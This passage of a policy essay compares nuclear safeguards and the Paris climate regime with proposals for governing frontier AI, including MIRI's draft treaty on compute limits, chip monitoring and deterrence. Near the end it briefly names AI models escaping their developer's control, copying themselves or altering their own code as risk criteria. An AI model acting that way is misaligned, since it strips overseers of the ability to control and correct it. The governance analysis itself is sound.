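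Cochran argues that the IAEA's significant quantities are far too large. NRDC estimated that a state with little technical skill could make a bomb with the power of 1,000 tonnes of TNT from 3 kg of plutonium, and that a highly skilled one would need only 1 kg. For a bomb of 20,000 tonnes, roughly the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki, its estimates were 6 kg and 3 kg. NRDC therefore proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary, as Moore explains in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025).

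The IAEA's 20 per cent line between low and high enrichment is also open to challenge. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, notes that uranium enriched to more than 10 per cent could in theory make a practical weapon. Cochran adds that further enriching one significant quantity of uranium from just under 20 per cent would yield about three significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium.

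The IAEA's defence was partly technical. It accepted that sophisticated designs need less material, but treated them as special cases available to states that already had nuclear weapons. It also considered it unreasonable to set a target that measurement could not meet, and pointed out that inspectors may still detect a smaller diversion, with a lower probability. Its political argument was that a regime strict enough to catch every small loss would be more intrusive than states would accept. Moore adds that if the agency halved the figure for plutonium, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already chronically short of money.

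The critics have the better case on the physics, since the agency concedes that a skilled designer needs less. But a lower number would make little difference at the example plant, where accounting cannot reliably detect the loss of 8 kg, let alone 1 kg. It would matter more at small plants and stores, where inspectors can measure precisely enough to use it. The critics' objection to the time limits is harder to answer. Cochran points out that a detection goal of one month is longer than the week or so a state would need to make weapon components from metal. He argues that even detection within that week would leave too little time for the agency to report and for diplomats to apply pressure.

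### Would the same approach work for AI?

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from this system. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, some of which treat the IAEA as a model. Whether similar safeguards would work for AI depends on how far AI shares the conditions that made nuclear safeguards possible.

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Supporters of the nuclear analogy see advanced chips as the equivalent for AI. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that chips are even easier to control, because each item on the main international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between 1 and 3. He would let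 a country import the most advanced chips only if it had a certified system for regulating frontier AI.

The nuclear comparison is less apt once a model has been trained. A state that wants a second bomb needs another 8 kg of plutonium, but anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can copy them at almost no cost. Hatz reports that even supporters of chip controls recognise that this risk has no direct nuclear parallel. IAEA safeguards are meant mainly to check governments, and each state protects its own material from theft with laws and armed personnel. An AI agency would find it harder to leave theft prevention to states, since a single theft could give another government the finished model. Belfield also concedes that his argument would weaken if better algorithms reduced the need for chips, or if developers could spread training over many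 small sites.

The production chain for frontier AI is visible in one respect, the power its data centres draw. Belfield cites a projection that the largest training run in 2030 could require a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people. Cochran quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for roughly one bomb a year would need less than 100 kilowatts and about 500 square metres of floor. A state could hide such a plant far more easily than the data centre.

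But an inspector who can see a data centre still can't tell what its chips are doing. A camera above a spent-fuel pond can show that somebody has removed fuel, whereas a building full of chips looks the same whether they are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was working on. Some of the writers Hatz reviews doubt that AI verification can ever match nuclear verification, but another, Baker, who studied nuclear arms control, thinks AI verification might be manageable if states concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

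The comparison is weakest in how quantity relates to harm. The dispute over plutonium concerns a factor of about eight, and the physics of a bomb does not change from year to year. AI regulators have used training compute as a similar threshold, most often set at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Belfield supports this approach because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a regulator who wants to act earlier needs a quantity known in advance. He assumes that more compute and data will continue to make models reliably more capable.

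A more capable model is not necessarily more dangerous, however. Belfield expects governments to raise the compute threshold over time so that it continues to cover only a few frontier systems. But if algorithms improve, developers will need less compute to reach the same dangerous capability, so a threshold based on harm would have to fall. A threshold that rises with the frontier identifies the largest models of the day, whereas a significant quantity, despite its faults, describes an amount of material that could make a bomb.

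Shared fear is the condition that governments are least able to create deliberately. Several authors in Hatz's review contrast the united reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima with today's disagreement about the risks of AI. But fear alone did not produce nuclear control. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have given an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites. They argue that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. Supporters of ambitious AI proposals take some encouragement from the same period, because Zaidi and Dafoe found that leaders between 1944 and 1951 seriously considered ideas that would normally have seemed naive. A new shock could make leaders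 similarly open to ambitious proposals for AI, but the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan suggests that Beijing would reject a plan built on American control of chips.

The treaty also left the leading nuclear powers largely unchecked. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France are covered only by voluntary offers, and the agency's conclusions for 2024 covered selected facilities in those countries, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI agency on this model would inspect the countries that are behind in AI and make exceptions for the United States and China, where most frontier AI comes from. The nuclear precedent for checking the leading powers is arms control between the superpowers, which did not rely on the IAEA.

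Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the two fields differ, partly because it shows what will not work. Some of the IAEA's rules also don't depend on any of the conditions above. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on its own premises, so the documents never leave the country. AI companies that worry about trade secrets could offer evaluators the same arrangement. A rule like paragraph 19 would be equally useful in a case like METR's visit to Anthropic, where much of the evidence was not made public. It would require evaluators who could not verify a company's claims to report that to a body with the power to act, even if they had not proved that the company had done anything wrong.

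## Draft AI agreements that set limits on computing power

Nuclear safeguards leave the leading powers largely unchecked, but an agreement on frontier AI would have to cover the United States and China, because most of what it would limit is there. In November 2025 the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a full draft of such an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains fifteen articles of treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. The team thinks that superintelligence built with current methods could well kill everyone, and wants states to postpone it, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely.

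### From an objective to numbers

Article I bars each party from developing or deploying superintelligence and requires it to stop anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. Parties must also avoid activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because nobody knows which further advance would produce it.

Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could never test for this ability directly, because the only conclusive test would be for the AI to destroy humanity. The agreement therefore presumes that a developer who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, whatever the real purpose of the work.

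| Limit | Value | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Above it, developers must report a training run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Nobody may train an existing model further by more than this |
| Strict Threshold | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Nobody may train a new model with more than this |
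| Covered chip cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

An H100 is an AI chip from the American firm Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so reaching the Monitored Threshold takes

10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

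or just over a week. Reaching the Strict Threshold takes two years, which makes a legal but unmonitored cluster a poor tool for a banned run. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could get there in under three hours.

Inspectors who visited once a month would miss such a training run. Article VII therefore provides for continuous on-site verification, with cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of the jobs that operators declare. It also suggests using the speed of connections between chips to tell training from ordinary use. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch the chips off.

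The Strict Threshold is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10<sup>24</sup>. The EU's AI Act singles out only models above 10<sup>25</sup>. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed other proposed agreements and found thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>. The IAEA could start from the physics of a bomb when it set its plutonium threshold at 8 kg. The ten-thousandfold spread across the AI proposals suggests that their drafters had no comparable starting point, and Scher and colleagues call their own numbers guesses.

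### Finding the chips

Each party would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, register it and bring it under monitoring. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them for permitted work, remotely if necessary. Any later transfer would need two weeks' notice and approval, and broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

Satellites can spot the power lines and waste heat of sites with 10,000 chips or more, and Scher and colleagues expect monitoring of these sites to begin on the first day. They allow ten days for clusters above 1,000 chips, 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest. The two-year period is longer than the 120 days in Article V, so a party could be in breach for more than a year without having hidden anything.

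Smuggled chips are a more serious gap. The drafters estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Just 1,000 H100s in a single hidden building, one per cent of the lower estimate, could reach the Strict Threshold in 12 days. They would draw about 0.7 megawatts, too little for power monitoring to pick out.

New chips are easier to track, because the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Taiwan's disputed status complicates its membership, so the drafters suggest copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

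### How better algorithms erode the limits

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they settle for compute for the same reason as Belfield: developers know the figure before training starts. Compute remains a steady guide to capability only while algorithms stay the same. If training becomes r times more efficient each year, a capability that once took C operations will after t years take

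C ÷ r<sup>t</sup>.

The draft's only rate for efficiency gains is threefold a year, an estimate that Ho and colleagues published in 2024. Progress may have sped up since. METR's finding at Anthropic suggests it has, but extra compute also raises benchmark scores, so the finding doesn't measure efficiency alone. The sixfold rate below is an assumption, included to show how much the results depend on the rate of progress. The table tracks the compute needed for a capability that initially takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and shows how far states would have to lower the cluster limit to keep the same protection.

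| Years | Compute needed at 3× a year | Cluster limit at 3× | Compute needed at 6× a year | Cluster limit at 6× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 chips | 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 chips |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.3 | 1.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.8 | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> (1/27) | 0.6 | 4.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> (1/216) | 0.07 |

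The capability falls below the Monitored Threshold after a little over four years at the threefold rate, or about two and a half years at the sixfold rate. Anyone with 16 chips could then train a model with that capability in a week without telling a government. States could lower the limits to keep pace, but within three years the cluster limit would be less than one H100, and inspectors would have to look for home computers. The drafters are unsure whether that is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

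Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A similar invention could arrive with little warning.

The draft agreement accounts for the possibility that better algorithms will let small training runs produce more capable systems. Its technical body can test models trained with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations to check whether this is happening. The body's director-general can lower a limit immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both approve the change. These provisions help states respond to better algorithms but don't slow their development, so the draft also proposes banning the research that produces them.

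### The ban on research

Article VIII restricts research on more capable or more efficient general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Officials would decide which of this research governments monitor and which they prohibit. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

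Critics doubt that anyone could verify such a ban, since officials cannot count ideas as they count chips. The draft relies instead on monitoring people. US and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. A large secret project would need some of these people as well as many chips, so intelligence agencies would probably notice it. The drafters are less confident about detecting a handful of researchers developing a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware, which could make the compute limits irrelevant.

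The draft also assumes that people do AI research. In August 2025 its drafters judged that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI, so they focused on training and let people keep using old models. OpenAI has since reported gains for its research agents that put that judgement in doubt. If existing models can do prohibited research, inspectors will have to check what users ask of them, which the drafters consider much harder than detecting a training run.

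### Non-members and the use of force

States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members could buy chips if they accepted monitoring, which would give other states a reason to join.

Any party may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state or company, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, parties must try sanctions and other pressure first. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. A country may leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, but it must give up or disable its large clusters, and it can still be a target of Protective Actions afterwards.

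Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. But inspectors lost track of Iran's most highly enriched uranium after those strikes. A strike on a data centre might likewise destroy the chips that inspectors knew about and push the rest of the programme into secrecy.

Under the draft, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus and must approve every challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site). Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence and everything the technical body collects. But if this information raised a suspicion and the other country refused a visit, then after an exchange of explanations there would be few options other than sanctions and force.

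### Three rival designs

Other proposals aim at different outcomes. Scholefield and colleagues want a conditional treaty that lets developers train models above a compute threshold if they pass audits. Belfield proposes AI counterparts of the IAEA and the NPT. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

| Proposal | Outcome sought | What triggers action | Enforcement |
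|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Nobody builds superintelligence until it is safe | A run or cluster breaks a limit | Denial of chips, sanctions, then sabotage or strikes |
| Scholefield and colleagues | No developer goes ahead with a model that poses unacceptable risk | An audit finds the risk unacceptable | National AI safety institutes pause development |
| Belfield | Countries develop frontier AI securely and share its benefits | A country fails to meet the agency's standards | Other countries withhold advanced chips |
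| Hendrycks and colleagues | No state dominates the others through AI, or loses control of it while trying | A rival judges a project too dangerous | Sabotage, with strikes as a later resort |

The conditional treaty would forgo the fewest benefits if frontier models turn out to be safe. Its auditors would examine a company's security and governance as well as its models, but the tests they need are immature. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a test can significantly change a model's results, and that the UK AI Security Institute does not think evaluations can currently certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, whereas one that passes may still be of little use to a terrorist. The treaty's strictness would therefore depend heavily on who bears the burden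 of proof. After an unclear result, a developer would have to pause if it must show that its model is safe, but could continue if the institutes must show that the model is dangerous.

Belfield proposes building an International AI Agency from the existing network of national safety institutes. Like the IAEA, it would spread the technology's benefits as well as set standards and monitor compliance. His Secure Chips Agreement would pressure countries that stayed out, which could not rely on stockpiles for long because chips soon become outdated. He thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China, because of US-China rivalry, Chinese objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. In that form, it would hold back Chinese developers without giving China any assurance about American ones. Belfield accepts that the scheme would encourage smuggling and home-grown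 chip industries, but points out that existing export controls already do.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that deterrence needs no lengthy negotiation because it already exists. They expect states to sabotage any rival's serious attempt to build a superintelligence, because a state that controlled one could dominate the others and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone. Their escalation ladder runs from espionage through covert interference with training, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make the ladder known, build data centres far from cities and agree not to harden them against attack. They also want inspections, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

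They dismiss a moratorium as toothless, arguing that armed forces want the capabilities it would halt and that neither side could check on the other. This criticism applies more strongly to a voluntary pause than to MIRI's draft, which provides for inspectors and the use of force. In practice, the draft and deterrence overlap a good deal, but the draft specifies in advance which training runs are prohibited, whereas under deterrence each state decides for itself which of its rival's projects are too dangerous.

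Covert sabotage is also hard to use as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault will not be deterred by it, and one whose training run fails for ordinary reasons may blame a rival. Better algorithms would weaken deterrence as well as compute limits, because they would allow smaller projects that are harder to find and attack.

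### Benefits forgone and power concentrated

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, imposing costs on industry and giving up America's technological lead. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. Their main reply is that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, while the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely.

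The 10 per cent figure is a matter of opinion. Even someone who put the chance at 1 per cent might accept a short halt. A halt lasting decades is harder to justify this way, because the medicines and economic growth forgone increase every year. The drafters concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They prefer an open-ended one because nobody knows how long the safety research will take, and because leaders could always end the pause early. Under the draft's rules, however, Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to relax the limits.

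Opponents also worry that tracking AI chips and researchers would give governments new tools of repression. The drafters reply that the current path is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, and that narrow legal powers and multilateral controls could limit abuse. Comparing the two dangers this way is reasonable if someone is close to building a superintelligence that people can control, but if AI progress would have stalled anyway, the world would have accepted the surveillance for nothing.

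The reply does not address a separate complaint from smaller countries, that two governments could rewrite the rules for everyone. Amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees, and other members can only make recommendations. The two governments on the council may admit others but are not required to.

### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. Stopping alone would achieve little, since they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They believe that leaders who understood the danger would act, and describe a possible path in six stages.

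The plan begins with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. The two governments would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on powerful systems each year and notify each other of large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test verification, and in the fourth the agreement would take effect. States would solve the safety problems in the fifth stage and build superintelligence in the sixth.

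Neither government signed even the September 2026 leaders' call, but the dialogue they were then preparing could lead to some of the early steps. Those steps would be useful even if the process went no further, because advance notice of a training run can prevent a misunderstanding whether or not the run's size is limited.

But a slow path to an agreement makes the draft's numbers obsolete. If the agreement took effect unchanged in late 2028, three years after its publication, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would, at the threefold annual rate, produce a model as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025. Negotiators would have to set new limits before signing. By then there would also be more chips in more places, possibly including secret state facilities. Scher and colleagues therefore want governments to start locating chips and funding verification research without waiting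 for an agreement.

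## The Paris temperature goal and its national pledges

Scher and colleagues put numbers into the first draft of their agreement and called them guesses. Climate negotiators first stated their goal in words and took 17 years to add a number. In the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, governments set out to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but they did not specify the level. They said only that it should be reached within a time frame that would let ecosystems adapt, keep food production safe and allow economies to go on developing.

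### From a word to two degrees

The 2°C goal originated outside the climate negotiations. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus pointed out that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside its range over the past several hundred thousand years. European environment ministers made 2°C their goal in 1996. At the Copenhagen summit in December 2009, a small group of leaders wrote the goal into an accord, which the full conference noted but did not adopt. The parties formally adopted the goal in Cancún a year later.

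Damage grows as the world warms, and researchers can estimate how much heat a crop or a coral reef will tolerate. But the evidence doesn't identify 2°C as the point where danger begins, so governments had to decide how much harm they would accept and who would bear it. Small island states, which rising seas could make uninhabitable, rejected the harm that 2°C would bring. In Cancún they secured a review of whether the limit should be 1.5°C, and experts in that review advised in 2015 that 2°C was a limit to defend, but not a safe level of warming.

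In Paris that December, the parties agreed to hold warming "well below 2°C" above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They also asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, to report on what 1.5°C would mean. In 2018 the panel projected that warm-water coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 per cent at 2°C. Politicians had therefore chosen the lower number before scientists had fully compared the two. The comparison supported their choice but did not settle it, since a government willing to lose the reefs could still have preferred 2°C.

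There is no agreed figure for how far below 2°C "well below" means, and the Paris Agreement does not specify how many years to average the temperature over. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses an average over several decades, so one hot year does not breach the limit. The lack of a set averaging period is probably why press reports in October 2026 put current warming at either about 1.4°C or about 1.5°C.

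### Pledge and review

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding emission targets, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris negotiators let each state write its own target. Each party submits a pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, every five years, and each pledge must go further than the last. The party also reports its emissions and progress every two years, and experts from other countries review the report. A global stocktake then adds up the collective effort, also every five years. The first ended in 2023, and the next is due in 2028, although National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030* notes that the IPCC's next report may not be ready in time.

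The Paris Agreement's binding duties are procedural. A state must submit a pledge and report on it, but it does not break the agreement by missing its target. A committee can ask a party why it has failed to file, but cannot impose penalties. The stocktake assesses all parties together and does not grade them individually. Passing 1.5°C also triggers no new duties.

Even the procedural duties have been hard to enforce. Fewer than a third of the parties had filed new pledges by 30 September 2025, according to UNEP's *the emissions gap report 2025* (2025). By the end of August 2026 there were 127, covering 154 parties, as The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* reports. (The European Union files one pledge for itself and its 27 members, which accounts for the difference.)

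The pledges are also hard to compare, because states choose the form of their pledges as well as the size. India promises to reduce emissions relative to the size of its economy, so it can meet its target while its total emissions rise. At COP31, the annual climate conference held in Antalya in November 2026, the parties failed to agree on guidance about the features of pledges, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). The item passes to the next conference.

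### From a temperature to a budget

A global goal becomes useful to planners once they can convert it into tonnes. Warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, and the IPCC's latest full assessment, from 2021, puts the ratio at about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. A further 0.1°C therefore allows

0.1 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 220 billion tonnes.

The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, so the allowance would last between five and six years. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports a similar 2026 estimate from UNEP, that five years of emissions at current levels, about 200 billion tonnes, raise peak warming by around 0.1°C.

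The ratio is uncertain, however. The IPCC's likely range runs from 0.27 to 0.63°C, which changes the answer a good deal:

| Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 | Budget for a further 0.1°C | Years at current emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27°C | 370 billion tonnes | 9 |
| 0.45°C | 220 billion tonnes | 5–6 |
| 0.63°C | 160 billion tonnes | 4 |

A carbon budget therefore depends on the chosen probability of meeting the temperature limit. In 2021 the IPCC calculated that the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but only 400 billion for a two-in-three chance. The Paris text does not specify which probability to use, and choosing one is another political judgement about how much harm is tolerable.

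Another easy mistake is to divide by total greenhouse gas emissions, which were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025. That total includes methane and other gases, to which the ratio does not apply. Those gases also cause warming, which uses up part of the warming that any temperature limit allows.

Nobody has divided the budget among states. An equal split of 220 billion tonnes would give each of roughly 8.2 billion people about 27 tonnes. A split that counted past emissions might give Americans nothing. The United States has emitted more than 440 billion tonnes since 1850, according to the Associated Press's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026), which is about 0.2°C of warming at the IPCC's ratio. Any formula would have made some large emitter refuse to sign. Letting states choose their own pledges avoided that dispute, but it also removed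 any reason to expect the pledges to add up to the goal.

### Where the goal stands in 2026

They do not add up to it. UNEP compares pledges and policies with the goal every year, and its last three reports give these projections for the end of the century:

| Report | If current policies continue | If states carry out their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
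| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

If states also met their net-zero targets, warming would be about 2.1°C. In its October 2026 report, UNEP concluded that the world could no longer avoid warming of more than 1.6°C. On the best path it assessed, temperatures peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and have about a 50 per cent chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent if states carried them out in full. Returning to 1.5°C would also require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air. By the same ratio as before, this removal would lower temperatures by only about 0.14°C, so cuts in short-lived gases such as methane would presumably have to provide much of the remaining cooling.

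The pledge figure got worse between 2025 and 2026 because the United States left the Paris Agreement and because scientists revised their estimates of past emissions, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The exit, the country's second, took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after it gave notice (News, *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect*, 2026). The United States has also given notice that it will leave the 1992 UN climate convention on 27 February 2027, which will make it the first country to do so, according to OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*. The administration argues that the international system imposes unfair burdens on Americans. It stayed away from COP31 and inserted a statement in UNEP's report that it "does not endorse or agree with" the analysis (NPR, *United Nations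 report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution*, 2026).

The United States has also stopped sending the UN its emissions data. UNEP could still calculate that American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70 per cent of the combined increase in the 124 countries whose emissions grew. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions without its cooperation, but METR could do much less at Anthropic without the company's permission.

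COP31 ended two days late without an overarching decision, so it produced no joint statement reaffirming 1.5°C, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The last draft acknowledged the coming overshoot but did not mention fossil fuels, and the EU, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected. Chatterjee and Kung, who write for the campaign group Third World Network, blame the EU's brinkmanship and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its faults.

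### Did the goal lower warming, or bind nobody?

Defenders of the Paris Agreement point to how far projected warming has fallen. Before the agreement, the world was on a path to about 4°C of warming, according to The Independent's *UN report*. The projection under current policies is now 2.8°C. Bill Hare, head of the think tank Climate Analytics, said in 2025 that the agreement had "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations", as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*.

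The fall is real, but it is unclear how much of it Paris caused. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster than in UNEP's 2015 scenarios, and cheap panels would have attracted buyers without a treaty. UNEP has evidence that national policies work. Across more than 220 evaluations, measures in the electricity sector cut emissions by an average of 9 per cent compared with having no such measures. It is unclear how many of those measures governments passed because of a promise made in Paris. Some of the movement in the projections also comes from a change of method rather than a change in emissions.

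Critics of the agreement have an easier case to prove. Global emissions have risen for most of the agreement's life, and UNEP cannot tell whether the small dip in 2025 is meaningful. Only six G20 members are likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. Modest targets are easier to meet, so this list is weak evidence of which countries have tried hardest. The United States, the largest historical emitter, left on a year's notice without a penalty.

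The goal seems to have influenced governments that were already inclined to act and had little effect on the rest. This still helps the climate, because each tonne of emissions avoided reduces warming slightly whatever other countries do. The UN estimates that American withdrawal adds about 0.1°C of warming, which is serious but does not cancel what other countries have done. The same arrangement would be much weaker against a danger that one participant can cause alone. If nine states keep a dangerous AI system from terrorists and a tenth publishes its weights, the nine have achieved very little.

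### A framework convention for AI

The 1992 convention has nevertheless inspired a proposal for AI. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) was written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. It suggests a treaty with a broad objective, "beneficial, safe and inclusive AI on behalf of all humanity", and separate protocols that states could negotiate as the need arose. Under that objective, the treaty would aim to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. The protocols could cover subjects ranging from access to AI in poor countries to military uses.

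The most urgent protocol would deal with public safety. It could sort AI systems into four tiers:

| Risk | What the protocol would require |
|---|---|
| Low | No internationally coordinated regulation |
| Higher | Licences based on common safety standards |
| Very high | Development and use only inside a joint international laboratory |
| Extreme | A ban until sufficient safety measures exist |

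A council would make the political decisions with advice from a scientific commission, and an agency would set standards and monitor compliance. A separate body would settle disputes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group of states start without the others, but they want the protocol to apply everywhere eventually so that no country can impose unacceptable risks on the rest.

The AI proposal goes well beyond pledge and review, because the council could forbid a system outright. But it doesn't define "extreme" numerically, just as the 1992 climate convention didn't define "dangerous". The tiers cannot work until someone sets a number, which took climate negotiators 17 years. Cass-Beggs and colleagues saw a small possibility in 2024 that systems posing global risks would arrive within a few years. They propose adopting a first version quickly and improving it, which is sensible if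 the first protocol already contains a usable limit.

They make a stronger case on money, arguing that states and companies will more readily promise to share AI's profits before anyone has earned them. They cite a proposed "windfall clause", under which a company would donate all its profits above a certain level, such as 1 per cent of world output. Climate finance shows that such a promise would need an agreed baseline. Countries agreed at COP30 to triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035, but a year later they had not agreed on what amount to triple, so nobody could check progress towards the goal.

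### A tolerable level of risk for AI

The closest AI equivalent of 2°C would be an agreed level of tolerable risk. In *AI risk thresholds*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, urged governments to begin setting one at the Paris AI summit of February 2025. It pointed out that nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines all have internationally defined risk thresholds.

Such a level could in principle be divided among developers like a carbon budget. As a hypothetical example, if states tolerated a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe caused by AI, and 20 developers worked at the frontier, an equal share would be 1 in 200,000 per year each, since very small independent chances add up almost exactly. A regulator could use such a share to decide whether to license a system.

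No regulator could tell whether a developer was within its share. Aircraft engineers can aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because they can test parts, learn how often each one fails and combine the rates. There is no comparable list of the ways a model might help a terrorist or escape its developer's control. The shares also may not add up to the total risk, because the danger from a model depends on who can use it, what defences exist and which other models are around, whereas a tonne of CO2 has the same effect whoever emits it.

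CFG proposed starting with rough limits and refining them. Governments would treat a model as particularly risky if it used more than a certain amount of training compute, or if it could help synthesise biological agents, copy itself, or alter and improve its own code. Experts would quantify these criteria where they could, and the summits would revise them regularly. CFG noted that regulators in radiology and food safety often set interim limits by expert consensus when data are scarce, but the summit did not agree on any such limits for AI.

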